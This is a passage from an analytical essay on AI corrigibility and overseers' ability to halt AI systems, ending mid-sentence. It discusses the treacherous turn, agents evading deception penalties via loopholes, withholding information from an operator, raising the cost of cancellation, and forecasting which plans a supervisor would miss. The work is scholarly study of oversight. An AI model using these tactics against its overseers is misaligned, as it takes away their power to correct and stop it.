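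*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, calls the eventual change in behavior a treacherous turn. In his story, people learn from years of experience with automated vehicles that smarter systems are safer. Researchers test a promising AI in a closed environment, find that it becomes more cooperative as it becomes more intelligent, and release it. The lesson holds up to some level of ability, then stops being true without any warning in the test results.

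How much a clean test proves depends on how well the system can predict what testers will notice. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a system is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave. If such a system would slip up during testing 60% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 4%. If it predicts the testers well enough to slip up only 1% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to 9.9%. Testing still catches systems that predict poorly, which are the less worrying ones.

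*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out the same difficulty in *King Lear*. Lear asks his daughters how much they love him while he still has a kingdom to divide among them, so each has a reason to give the answer he wants, true or not.

Bostrom warns against reading the idea of a treacherous turn too narrowly. A system might accept its own termination if it expected the engineers to draw a reassuring but false lesson from the failure and build a successor with similar goals. A system might also have no plan to betray anyone at first. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy could be sincerely helpful for years, until it becomes capable enough to find that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully. If people could still stop it at that point, it would have a reason to hide the discovery. *Scheming AIs* (2023) notes that some later definitions of a treacherous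 turn require strategic betrayal, unlike Bostrom's.

A system can behave well for strategic reasons even if its forecast is wrong. According to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), this behavior depends on whether the system expects the threat of modification to go away eventually. A system that wrongly thinks its chance will come next year behaves just as well this year as one that is right. The accuracy of the forecast matters more when the system acts.

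### Why a penalty for deception leaves the incentive in place

Designers could try penalizing an agent for deceiving the overseer or interfering with the button, but Soares and colleagues reject this. Suppose the agent believes its programmers meant to give it a different goal from the one it has. It still gains if they think the two match. The penalty lowers its score for some ways of producing that belief, so it does better to look for ways that the designers' definition of deception doesn't cover. Even if it never finds one, the designers have built a machine that searches for ways to mislead them. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

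*Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the general pattern. If a penalty excludes the plan that scores best, the new best plan is often a similar one that the penalty's wording doesn't cover. For example, if designers tell an AI to make people happy and then forbid it to administer heroin, it is likely to choose another chemical with much the same effect. The designers can forbid that one too, but the problem can return whenever the system becomes able to consider more plans. People behave similarly when a law closes a profitable loophole and they move to whatever is barely legal.

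The pattern requires a large number of possible plans. In tic-tac-toe, designers could forbid the center square and check every alternative, so the system could not surprise them. *Nearest unblocked strategy* therefore recommends listing what a system may do instead of what it may not. A purchasing agent that could choose only among twenty approved suppliers, at agreed prices and on a fixed form, would have few alternatives when a plan was blocked, but it would also be much less useful when all twenty suppliers were out of stock.

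### A robot that doesn't ask

A forecast can make an override useless even when the system, unlike the agent discussed so far, wants exactly what its overseer wants. The clearest example builds on a model called the Oversight Game.

In *The Oversight Game*, a trained system proposes an action at each step, and a control layer chooses either to "play", which carries out the action, or to "ask". At the same time, the human chooses to "trust" or to "oversee". She can change or stop the action only if the system asks and she oversees, so she cannot override a system that plays. The paper assumes this to represent settings where forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible, and to isolate what would lead a system to defer by choice.

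Under the main theorem's conditions, if switching from asking to playing in some situation makes the system better off, it can't make the human worse off. One condition is that the two sides' incentives move together in a precise sense, which they do automatically if both receive the same reward. Another is that the human doesn't benefit simply from the system asking her more often. A weaker guarantee holds if each side's reward differs from a shared one by up to $\kappa$ per step. The human's loss is then at most $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight on the next step relative to this one. With $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that allows a loss of 40, so small disagreements can add up to a large loss over many steps.

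The model did well in simulation. A system first learned to cross a grid without lava. After lava was added, it learned to ask its simulated overseer near the lava, and the overseer learned to step in there. On safe stretches, the system mostly acted without asking and the overseer mostly didn't intervene. Entries into lava fell from about 15% to zero. In a second experiment, a language model played the human in 144 scenarios where an assistant used software tools. Both experiments gave the two players a shared reward that penalized unsafe actions, so they provide little evidence about a system with other aims. The theory also assumes that neither side has private information.

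*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) drops that last assumption. In its main example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast retrieval from the top shelf of a loaded rack. Its sensors have detected a failing bracket, and it predicts that the retrieval will probably bring the stack down. The floor operator can't read the sensors. If the rack is sound, the retrieval is worth +430 on average. If the bracket is failing, it is worth −840, mostly because of a 70% chance that the stack topples into the aisle. Stopping the robot is worth 0.

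The operator puts the chance of danger at 30%, so to her the retrieval has an expected value of

$$0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = +49$$

She would let it go ahead even if the robot asked, unless she took the asking as a sign of danger. The robot predicts this correctly. Asking would take up time and attention worth 100 and change nothing, so it doesn't ask, and the stack probably comes down. If she had put the danger at 35% instead of 30%, she would have been ready to stop the retrieval, and the robot would have asked.

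In Tong's example, the robot correctly predicts what the operator will decide without its information, then treats that prediction as a reason to withhold the information. It does this even though it has no goal of escaping supervision. Both sides lose, whereas the file-deleting assistant that Garber and colleagues described bypasses its user because doing so is better for both of them on average.

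A credible warning fixes this. Suppose both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. Then a request tells the operator that the bracket is failing, and she stops the retrieval, whatever she thought of the odds before. The robot doesn't know how much she minds an accident. It gives even odds that she is someone who would want to stop a dangerous retrieval, and otherwise she would be content to let it run. Averaged over safe and dangerous racks, the gain compared with never asking is

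$$0.30 \times (0.5 \times 840 - 100) = 0.30 \times (420 - 100) = 96$$

The robot does better by asking as long as it thinks there is at least about a 12% chance that she would want to stop it. Her own estimate of the danger no longer affects whether the robot should ask, but it still affects how much the arrangement is worth.

Repeated rounds can also fix the failure. If the robot keeps making the same dangerous retrieval, 90% of attempts end with a toppled stack or a dropped item. This never happens with a sound rack, so the operator soon learns that the rack is unsound, but only through the accidents her override was meant to prevent. Alternatively, the robot can ask even though it expects her to ignore the request this time, because asking will change how she responds next time. Tong shows that such a fixed policy does better than never asking if the robot gives enough weight to later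 rounds, but the best policy over many rounds is still an open problem. The clear-cut results assume that she can only accept or stop a proposal, and that how much she minds an accident is unrelated to whether the rack is sound.

The credible warning works because the robot's goal is to share its information with her. With a system that has other goals, the warning could make things worse. Once she understands that the robot prompts her only when it has found a hazard, she will take the absence of a prompt to mean that the rack is sound, and a system whose goal was to complete the retrieval regardless would only have to withhold the prompt.

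### What the strategic argument assumes

Tong's example needs no conflict of aims, but the rest of the argument does, and critics think its defenders assume one too readily. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and prefers to eat it, but when told to drop it, prefers to drop it and does. Thorstad argues that Thornley's first theorem covers only the preferences an agent has before anyone asks it to stop. A request to stop is evidence that carrying on may do serious harm, and gives an agent that cares about people's wishes a direct reason to comply.

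This seems right about requests that people actually make, but it is less of an answer to an agent that arranges things so that nobody makes one. To be safe in the purchasing example, the agent would have to give the objection the supervisor would raise if she fully understood plan B as much weight as one she actually voices. An agent could do this, and the theorems don't rule it out, but it requires more than obeying requests.

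Tarsney allows that real AI systems may predictably have values that make them disinclined to seek power. Clark argues that even a benevolent goal may not stop a system from avoiding override. A system that aims at everyone's welfare has no reason to harm humanity, but it can make an override less likely without harming anyone. Even if it did some harm to its overseers, they are a small share of the people whose welfare it counts. Under Clark's assumptions, if neutralizing the overseers would gain the system 1% of the most its goal could achieve, concern for their welfare deters it only if they make up at least 1% of the population, or 80 million of 8 billion people. The calculation adds up welfare across people and assumes that only the overseers are harmed and that the system sees no value in correction. Clark accepts that a system that expected oversight to catch its mistakes would have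 a reason to preserve it, and that this reason wouldn't shrink as the population grows.

The argument also assumes that the agent knows about the override and can affect it. MuZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, lacks both the knowledge and the means, as Thornley notes, so its preferences make no difference to whether people can shut it down. An agent with access to email, money and code has far more plans available than MuZero does. Suppose each plan has a 1% chance of being both acceptable to the overseer and nearly as good for the agent as the one she would stop. If the chances are independent, which they wouldn't quite be, an agent with 20 plans has an 18% chance of finding at least one such plan, and an agent with 1,000 plans is almost certain to find one.

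The agent's most serious practical difficulty is that its forecast has to be right about the particular plans it picks. For example, an agent might have 100 plans that would serve its own aims, of which the supervisor would halt 90. If its forecasts are 95% accurate, the agent will, on average, correctly clear 9.5 of the 10 plans she would allow, but also wrongly clear 4.5 of the 90 she would halt. About a third of the plans that look safe to the agent would therefore bring a halt, and each halt might show the supervisor what the agent was trying to do. An agent that is merely good at prediction would be taking a large risk, though at 99.9% accuracy, less than 1% of the plans that look safe would bring a halt.

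People may also be harder to forecast than simple models assume. *Q-OIL* (2026) analyzed data on when people take over from an automated system and found that the quality of the system's latest action hardly predicted whether they would step in. They tended to step in after progress had stalled or gone backward over several steps. An agent that judged each order separately could therefore badly misjudge when the supervisor would intervene. An agent that tracked how the past month had looked to her would do better, so the finding counts mainly against crude forecasts.

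A treacherous turn requires a system to forecast what will happen the first time people can't stop it, a situation it has never met. An argument Thorstad makes in defense of optimism about AI systems' aims also bears on whether a system could do this. Some formal arguments that systems would resist shutdown rest on the assumption that training doesn't constrain what a system does in unfamiliar situations. Thorstad objects that a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake either, even if it has never seen one. But if respect for people's wishes carries over to new situations in this way, a system's understanding of how people react presumably does too.

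## The view that an override controls because it is predicted

In the example of the three plans, an agent without plan B would have chosen plan C, which was good for the company, and the supervisor wouldn't have had to stop anything. The agent's reward would have been just as faulty, so the company would have benefited only because the agent predicted what she would stop.

The political scientist Carl Friedrich described this kind of influence in 1937 and called it the rule of anticipated reactions. In his example, someone asks Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, how much public opinion affects foreign policy. Crowe can think of only one case, a dispute over Venezuela, in which public opinion forced the office to change course. Friedrich thought such reversals were the wrong measure of the public's influence. Officials discussed almost daily how the public and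 Parliament would react to a move, and because they usually predicted the reaction correctly, they rarely had to reverse a decision.

In Friedrich's other example, the British foreign secretary, Lord Grey, hesitated before the First World War to say that Britain would fight alongside France and Russia, because he expected the announcement to bring down the cabinet. Friedrich thought Grey was probably right about the cabinet, but that the hesitation was a terrible mistake. An agent that acts on a forecast of its overseer's decisions repeats her errors as well as her good judgments. Of the 100 orders in the earlier example, the supervisor halted 18 bad ones and 8 good ones. If an agent foresees all 26 halts and drops those orders, the company ends up where it would have been anyway, but the supervisor never sees the 8 good orders and has less chance of discovering that she was wrong about them.

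The philosopher Philip Pettit has a related idea about how citizens control a government. Pettit (2024) describes active protest in the media, the courts and the streets, and its "standby" counterpart, in which the public is ready to protest against things the government might do. Elsewhere he calls this kind of control virtual. Pettit (2009) gives the example of a rider who lets the reins hang slack. The rider is still in control, because the rider will pull the reins if the horse goes the wrong way.

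The rider can correct the horse when it strays, even if it doesn't expect the pull, as long as the rider can see where it is going and the reins hold. Crowe's colleagues changed course because they expected a reaction. A supervisor has both kinds of control over an agent that forecasts badly, since she can halt whatever it gets wrong. As its forecasts improve, she relies more on the agent anticipating her reaction, and it gets harder to tell whether she could still correct it directly.

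Pettit was criticizing this kind of control. People who live at someone else's mercy censor their own choices and try to please the powerful, and he thinks this makes them unfree even if nobody interferes with them. An overseer might welcome an AI system that careful, but an agent can please her with cheerful order summaries as well as with good orders.

### Telling unused power from no power

Suppose the supervisor hasn't halted an order all year. The agent may be dropping every order she would object to, it may have learned what she overlooks, or it may never have had a tendency to place bad orders. She may also have stopped reading the queue. Any of these would leave the log of halts empty. This illustrates the standing objection to explaining events by anticipated reactions, which is that one can credit anybody with an influence that leaves no trace.

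Friedrich's formulation partly meets the objection because it requires at least one visible reversal. If Parliament once forced the Foreign Office to back down, it probably influences many decisions that nobody reverses. But reversals become rarer as forecasts improve. Suppose the agent considers 1,000 orders a year, of which the supervisor would halt 260. If the agent foresees 90% of those halts and withholds those orders, she still stops 26 a year, which is plenty of evidence that her veto works. If it foresees 99.9% of them, she stops about one order every four years.

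She can also look for the influence by changing what she wants. If she announces that from Monday she will halt any order with a delivery time over three weeks, and such orders fall from 20% of the total to 1% without a halt, her preferences are clearly affecting what the agent drafts. This doesn't show that the halt button is responsible, since the agent might just be doing as she asks. To find out, she could tell the agent that the button will be off for a week, but if the agent behaves only because of the button, that week could be expensive. She would also learn little from the announcement about harms she doesn't know to look for, since an agent that stops proposing slow deliveries could still be hiding a supplier's name.

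### When pressing costs more than letting it go

So far we have assumed that the supervisor is willing to press the button whenever the agent gives her a reason. Sometimes she would rather not, and an agent that forecasts well will predict her reluctance.

Suppose the agent can sign standing contracts by itself. The supervisor learns of a contract from a weekly report, after three departments have planned their work around the deliveries. If the agent signs a bad contract and she leaves it running, she loses 10. If she cancels it, she loses 15, because the departments have to start over. If the agent doesn't sign, she loses nothing. For the agent, signing is better than not signing if the contract runs, but much worse if she cancels, so it signs only when it predicts that she won't cancel. Its prediction is right with probability $p$, whatever kind of supervisor she is.

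If she decides case by case, she will never cancel, since losing 10 is better than losing 15. The agent correctly forecasts this with probability $p$ and signs, so her expected payoff is $-10p$. If she commits to canceling, the agent signs only when its forecast is wrong, and her expected payoff is $-15(1-p)$.

| Accuracy of the forecast | She decides case by case | She is committed to canceling |
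|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −5 | −7.5 |
| 0.6 | −6 | −6 |
| 0.8 | −8 | −3 |
| 0.9 | −9 | −1.5 |
| 0.99 | −9.9 | −0.15 |

The committed overseer does better than the flexible one when $p$ is above 0.6. Below that, she deters too few contracts to justify the costly cancellations she carries out. As the forecast improves, the flexible overseer does steadily worse and the committed one steadily better. In this example at least, whether prediction weakens an override depends on whether the overseer commits.

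If a cancellation costs her $c$ instead of 15, and $c$ is more than 10, commitment wins when

$$p > \frac{c}{10 + c}$$

With a cost of 90, the forecast has to be more than 90% accurate. If $c$ is below 10, she doesn't need a commitment, because canceling is the better choice even after the fact and the agent can foresee that too. Designers therefore have a reason to keep the cost of stopping low. A system with the property called caution, which people could stop without ending up worse off than some agreed neutral level, would spare her much of the problem. A self-interested agent, however, has a reason to raise the cost. An overseer who decides case by case would cancel at a cost of 9 but not at 11, so an agent that raises the cost from 9 to 11, perhaps by persuading one more department to rely on the deliveries, no longer has to take the possibility of being stopped into account.

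### Whether to press once the harm is done

As in Newcomb's problem, the supervisor decides only after the predictor has acted on its forecast of her. The decision theories disagree about what she should do, and the disagreement depends on how much she already knows. With an accuracy above 0.6, they give these answers:

| When she decides | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent makes its forecast | Commit to canceling, if she can | Commit | Commit |
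| After the forecast, but before she learns whether it signed | Don't cancel | Cancel if it signed | Cancel if it signed |
| After she learns that it signed | Don't cancel | Don't cancel | Cancel |

On causal decision theory, a commitment is worth making if it comes early enough to change what the agent forecasts. After the forecast, canceling can only turn a loss of 10 into a loss of 15. Evidential decision theory gives a different answer in the second row, because her readiness to cancel is good evidence that the agent foresaw a cancellation and didn't sign. Once she has read in the weekly report that the agent did sign, her decision is no longer evidence about that, so the evidential theorist also leaves the contract alone.

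Under functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, she chooses as though she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it is computed, including in the agent's model of her. She therefore compares policies. At 90% accuracy, canceling after a signature averages −1.5 and leniency averages −9, so she follows the policy of canceling even when doing so leaves her 5 worse off on that occasion.

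The usual example in favor of such policies is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver who reads people well finds a traveler stranded in the desert, and will drive him to town only if he expects the traveler to pay him on arrival. Once in town, the traveler is safe, so by both causal and evidential reasoning he should keep his money. But if he is someone who reasons this way, the driver leaves him in the desert. According to functional decision theory, he should pay.

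The supervisor's case is harder to accept than the hitchhiker's. The hitchhiker pays when his disposition has worked and he is safely in town. A supervisor disposed to cancel has to do so only when that disposition has failed to deter the agent. A critic can say that she is throwing away 5 points for a benefit she can already see she isn't getting. Her defender can reply that a supervisor who listens to this critic will receive many more bad contracts. Both are right about the numbers, but they disagree about whether to judge the act or the policy. I don't think the example could settle that for anyone who wasn't already inclined one way.

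Functional decision theory also recommends canceling only if the agent's forecast depends on how she reasons. An agent that relies only on the day of the week and the size of the contract would make the same forecast no matter how resolute she was. The $p$ in the formulas must be the agent's accuracy after she adopts the new policy, and an agent trained on hundreds of lenient decisions may take a while to learn that policy.

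That delay gives the causal theorist a reason to cancel too, because the agent will use her cancellations to predict her later choices. Suppose the agent keeps expecting leniency and signs three more bad contracts before it adjusts. Canceling them costs her 45, compared with the 27 she would expect to lose by staying lenient at 90% accuracy. After that she saves 7.5 each time, so three more occasions more than recover the extra 18. She loses this reason to cancel if both sides know which contract will be the last. She has nothing to gain by canceling that one, the agent can foresee this, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier contract in turn.

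### Binding herself beforehand

All three theories favor an early commitment, but deciding to be tough may not be enough to make one. In the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay someone $1 million for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon that causes a day of illness. The money arrives before the afternoon, and the person can keep it without drinking the toxin. Someone who knows that he will have no reason to drink will find it hard to form the intention. A supervisor who knows that she always does what is best at the time has the same difficulty intending to cancel.

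Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, distinguished threats that only tell the other side what one would do anyway from threats to do something one would have no incentive to do. The supervisor's threat to cancel would be the first kind if she lost only 8 by canceling. Because she would lose 15, it is the second kind, and she has to change her incentives or give up the choice. In Schelling's house-buying example, a buyer who would pay $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying more than $16,000 would now leave him worse off than not buying, so he only has to show the seller the bet.

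He also described how a threat can make carrying it out unnecessary: "The more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment." Similarly, the last column of the first table shows fewer cancellations as better forecasts make the agent more certain.

An overseer could adapt several of the devices in Schelling's essay. She could have the payment system cancel every unapproved contract automatically and let nobody make exceptions, much as Yale protected its instructors by not letting them change a recorded grade. She could give the decision to an auditor who is paid to enforce the rule and bears none of the departments' losses. Or she could stake her reputation, including her reputation with the agent, on enforcing the rule. The chips that stop unless they receive a keep-alive message are only a partial commitment, because stopping is the default but an authority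 that dreads the consequences can still send the next message.

Each device also introduces another person who could be influenced. Schelling pointed out that the seller could pay the third party to release the buyer from the bet. An agent that can't persuade the supervisor might try the auditor, or whoever maintains the payment system. The three departments will probably lobby too, with some justification, since they bear most of the burden of the policy the supervisor has committed to.

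In Schelling's examples, a commitment is useless until the other side knows about it and believes it, so negotiators work hard to make their resolve visible. An agent that forecasts its overseer well can detect real resolve without a demonstration, and it will also see through a bluff. An overseer who makes threats but always relents might restrain a poor forecaster for years, but a good one would call her bluff on the first contract.

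### Where the threat of a halt deters nothing

The agent in the illustration strongly disliked cancellation, but many systems may have little to lose from a halt. In the example of the three plans, plan A is worth 10 to the agent if it goes through and nothing if the supervisor halts it, while plan C is worth a safe 6. Leaving B aside, the agent should try A only if the chance of a halt is below 40%. That assumes it gets one attempt. If it can propose C after she halts A, it loses nothing by trying A first, and it should do so if there is any chance that she will let A through. If it loses 1 point when A is halted, she has to halt A more than 80% of the time to deter it.

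Her credibility has to be measured against that figure. If she notices plan A 90% of the time and follows through in 80% of those cases, she halts it 72% of the time, which isn't enough. Random inspections could make gaps in her coverage harder to exploit, but they wouldn't make her less likely to relent.

Some agents would sign regardless of what they forecast, either because they malfunction or because they are rewarded at signing and nothing afterward affects the reward. With such an agent, a commitment to cancel costs the supervisor an extra 5 every time. She may not know which sort of agent she has, but at 90% accuracy the commitment is still worth it in the contract example unless the agent would sign regardless more than 60% of the time. That margin is fairly wide, though it shrinks as cancellations get more expensive.

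An agent that can be deterred might also make itself impossible to deter. Schelling noted that the best defense against a threat is to act before the other side makes it, and the next best is to commit oneself to acting. If the agent has irrevocably promised a supplier that it will sign, the overseer's rule no longer affects what it does. Schelling also described two negotiators who each mail a binding offer before the other's arrives, leaving both bound to incompatible positions. If an overseer and a system each committed themselves this way, expecting the other to yield, they would end up with both the bad contract and the cancellation.

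A halt can also come too late to deter the agent. Suppose a running contract is worth 1 point a week to the agent, and a cancellation costs it 4 points. If the supervisor is certain to cancel after $t$ weeks, signing is worth $t - 4$, so the prospect of cancellation deters the agent only if she would cancel within four weeks. If she would cancel later, the agent gains by signing even when it foresees the cancellation perfectly. The extreme case is a system planning a treacherous turn, which waits until it expects that nobody will be able to stop it. No rule about what people will do afterward gives that system a reason to hold back, unless it doubts its own forecast.

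The last weakness is in the rule itself. If the supervisor commits to canceling any contract longer than a year, she has told the agent that eleven months is safe, and it can sign for eleven months with automatic renewal. Suppose the agent has an equally harmful option outside the rule on 30% of occasions, and takes it each time. At 99% accuracy, her expected loss is

$$0.7 \times 0.15 + 0.3 \times 10 \approx 3.1$$

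This is still far better than the 9.9 she would lose by deciding case by case. But nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the gap in the rule, and a better forecast won't reduce it.

She could try a broader rule, such as canceling any contract that "isn't in the company's interest." Broad wording covers more harms but is easier to dispute. Schelling observed that a negotiator can undo an opponent's commitment by showing that its terms are too ambiguous for anyone to tell whether the opponent has kept it. An agent that writes well could argue plausibly that almost any contract is in the company's interest, and a supervisor facing a loss of 15 would have a strong incentive to be persuaded.

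## The view that a system may act on the instruction it predicts

Suppose the supervisor has gone home, an order is due to go out at midnight, and at eleven the supplier emails to say its bank details have changed. The purchasing agent is nearly certain she would halt the order if she saw the email, so it holds the order until morning, though nobody has told it to. She would probably be glad it did, and annoyed if it had sent the money because she hadn't told it to stop.

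Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks systems that behave this way could be safe to build even when they are very capable. His essay, also titled *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017), describes an "act-based" agent, which tries to satisfy its overseer's short-term preferences. Those preferences include wanting the agent to keep her informed, help her fix its mistakes and turn off when she presses the button, so it does these things for the same reason it orders the paper she asked for.

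Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, an act-based agent doesn't need to learn anything from the button press to have a reason to turn off. It turns off "because that's what the overseer prefers," and the overseer prefers this even if the agent predicted the press perfectly.

The system's predictions don't have to be perfect. An agent with a crude model of people can still predict that they want a machine to turn off when they press the off button, and that they don't want it to lie to them. If it is considering a plan because the plan would mislead someone, it should easily predict that the person would object. Yudkowsky has suggested that such judgments only seem easy to humans. Christiano replies that working out whether a given plan misleads someone is much simpler than inventing a plan that does, so an agent able to deceive strategically should also be able to recognize deception.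 Smarter agents make better predictions, so if systems in the near future predict well enough to be corrigible, their successors should too.

On this view, the override becomes less necessary as the system predicts it more accurately, whereas on the strategic view it becomes easier to avoid. But this argument shows only that a capable agent can tell what its overseer would object to. Christiano assumes that the agent is "benign", meaning that it acts in accordance with her preferences. An agent that only wanted fast confirmations could use the same knowledge to hide from her what she would object to. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in building a benign agent.

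### Approval-directed agents

Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes Christiano's design for such an agent, Arthur, which predicts the judgments of a human, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate anything himself, and Arthur can imagine him spending hours on a decision with help from assistants and powerful computers. Stopping is one of the possible actions, so Arthur stops whenever it expects that Hugh would rate stopping highest.

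The ratings have to reflect what is at stake. Suppose Arthur is about to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying off has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Christiano recommends a very bad rating for driving onto an unsafe bridge and a small penalty for needless caution. If those ratings are −1,000 and 0.9, driving has an expected rating of

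$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = -9.01$$

while staying off has 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.901. A log of halts lacks this information. A purchasing agent that learned only from the log could predict very accurately which orders the supervisor stops without knowing which of them would have bankrupted the company.

An agent that maximized the ratings it would actually receive would have a reason to deceive or brainwash the person giving them. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026) explains how approval direction is supposed to avoid this. The agent judges a plan to brainwash its overseer by predicting what she, as she is now, would think of it. She would hate the plan, even though she would approve once it had worked. Byrnes compares this to a man, Alex, who takes pride in his honesty because someone he admires values honesty. Alex would love that person's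 approval, but the thought of winning it by a trick puts him off because he imagines what that person would think of the trick.

In the example of the three plans, the agent predicted that the supervisor would let plan B through when it reached her queue. An approval-directed agent instead predicts what she would say after considering the plan at length, which is presumably no. The agent can check its forecasts of her behavior against every order she opens, including the ones she skims on Friday afternoons, but it can check its forecasts of her considered opinion only on the rare occasions when she considers something at length. Christiano's claim that prediction improves with capability is therefore better supported for forecasts of her behavior than for forecasts of her considered opinion, which his design relies on.

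The agent needs a learned stand-in for the overseer because no human could evaluate the billions of plans involved. Byrnes lists two open problems with this stand-in. It may come to differ from the real person, and a commenter on the essay adds that there may be no feedback to correct it when it does. It is also limited by what the overseer knows. If the agent thinks of an idea in physics that she couldn't follow, her imagined approval doesn't indicate whether it should pursue the idea. Byrnes thinks the human case shows that this kind of motivation is possible, but doesn't claim to know whether it leads to a safe design.

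Christiano's partial answer to the first problem is that, when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him even if Arthur correctly predicts what he wants. Otherwise Arthur won't consult him when it is confident but wrong, because it can't distinguish those cases from the ones where it is confident and right. Consultation also lets the overseer measure how accurate the predictions are. Suppose the purchasing agent records its prediction before the supervisor answers, and 5% of its confident predictions are wrong. If she checks 60 of them at random, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If only one in a thousand is wrong, she has a 6% chance. Spot checks can therefore expose an agent that is often wrong, but they offer little protection against a rare but disastrous error.

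### Whether a roughly corrigible system improves

Christiano thinks corrigible agents would help correct early mistakes about human values. Agents usually prefer to build other agents that share their own preferences, which could carry such a mistake into every later version. But a corrigible agent that knows its overseer's preferences only approximately can still tell that she would want the approximation improved. It will therefore help her improve it, and will build successors that serve her preferences rather than its own distorted copy of them. Christiano calls the result a broad "basin of attraction", in which a system that starts close enough to being corrigible becomes more corrigible over time.

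As a rough illustration, suppose each redesign of the purchasing agent removes half of the existing mismatch with the supervisor's preferences, because the agent helps her look for it, and adds 1 point of new mismatch. The mismatch then settles at about 2 points. Without that help, it would reach 20 points after 20 redesigns. But some errors might make the agent less willing to help, and the mismatch would then start to accumulate. If 1% of redesigns introduced such an error, the chance that 20 redesigns would avoid one is about 82%.

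Christiano accepts that some small changes to a system would have this effect. On his view, the task is to build systems whose likely errors don't. An agent that shares its overseer's long-term goals and accepts correction only as a means to them wouldn't qualify, because a slight difference in goals could make the two adversaries.

Yudkowsky wants an agent to do more than predict approval. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an agent that sees itself as its programmers see it, as an incomplete system that may contain errors they are right to want to fix. Such an agent would ask before doing anything large or strange, even if its calculations strongly favored going ahead. An agent that only predicts its programmers' approval might not ask, because it is uncertain about what they would say but not about whether its method of predicting this is sound.

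According to Christiano's postscript, Yudkowsky also argues that people shouldn't rely on corrigibility that a system has learned from examples unless the principle is simple enough for them to formalize and check. A system that seemed corrigible while it was less intelligent than humans might reconsider the principle once it was more intelligent, and behave in extreme ways. Christiano expects corrigibility to shape how the system reasons, rather than be one more principle for it to reconsider. He concedes that learned corrigibility is no protection if the learning itself fails in unfamiliar situations, and he proposes adversarial training, in which people search for cases that make the system fail and train it on those. The concession seems large, because the situations in which an override matters most are often unfamiliar.

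Other objections concern how to build such an agent. Christiano's method, called amplification, breaks a hard task into small pieces that a learned copy of the overseer can handle. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky complains that Christiano's answers to one objection tend to make other difficulties worse. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* argues that an overseer who deals only with small pieces loses some of what a person understands about the whole task, probably too much to remain corrigible. For example, a supervisor who saw a contract one line at a time might approve every line, even if she would have refused to sign the whole contract.

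Carlsmith (2025) notes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that a system that respects people's wishes but also has some long-term goals may still look for the nearest unblocked strategy. An approval-directed agent that also cared a little about fast confirmations would have a reason to search for plans that its model wrongly predicts the supervisor would approve.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

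Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes training a system to be corrigible to a particular person, its principal, and to have no other goals. He calls this Corrigibility as Singular Target, or CAST. In an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms argued that a system's reasons to resist shutdown come from its other goals.

*Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* summarizes the behavior Harms has in mind. The system keeps records of its reasoning, alerts the user to problems the user would want to notice, asks about its plans as often as the user would like, and shuts down when told to, using common sense about how quickly. To do all of this, the system must predict the user's wishes, but it is slow to treat a predicted wish as an instruction. If the user would prefer that people in another country didn't die of malaria, the system should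 still hesitate to conclude that the user wants it to fix that. Harms also tried to express corrigibility as an equation, roughly the principal's empowerment multiplied by low impact, under the heading "Formal (Faux) Corrigibility".

A corrigible system whose principal dies has nobody left to instruct it. Harms originally thought that if the principal died or went missing for a long time, the system should write a note explaining the situation, finish any order it was carrying out, and shut down, unless the principal had named a successor or left other instructions. Harms (2026) abandons this view in *Should Corrigibility Edge Cases Provoke Shutdown?* and now thinks the system should become passive, meaning that it should stop acting on the world but keep listening and thinking. The principal might not be dead, and people can correct a mistake more easily if the system can still hear them.

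Shutdown is the action people most readily trust a system to take without being told, but even shutting down can be a mistake if the system's forecast is wrong. The purchasing agent faced a similar choice at eleven o'clock. If it held the order and kept checking for messages, the supervisor could reply from home that she knew about the new bank details. If it switched itself off, nobody could tell it anything until morning. But a passive system that keeps thinking also keeps its ability to act, and from outside it might look the same as one waiting for people to stop paying attention. Harms presents the new view as a best guess.

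There is little evidence yet on whether training can produce such a system. At the time of the interview with Wiblin, essentially nobody had tested CAST with benchmarks or training runs. Harms has since set up a fund for research on corrigibility. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (2026), which announces awards to about two dozen researchers, Harms says that none of the past year's publications was a huge leap in understanding.

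### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Christiano and Harms describe corrigibility in words, which makes it hard to tell how much is lost when a system follows a forecast of an instruction instead of the instruction. Carey and Everitt (2023) compare the two formally in *Human Control*. In their model, the system makes a decision, the human responds, and the system makes a second decision, then shuts down or continues. They write $H=0$ when the human asks for shutdown and $S=0$ when the system and any agents it has created shut down. $U$ is how well things turn out for the human, and $U_{S=0}$ is how well they would have turned out if the system had shut down. They then define three properties.

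Obedience means that the system would shut down if told to:

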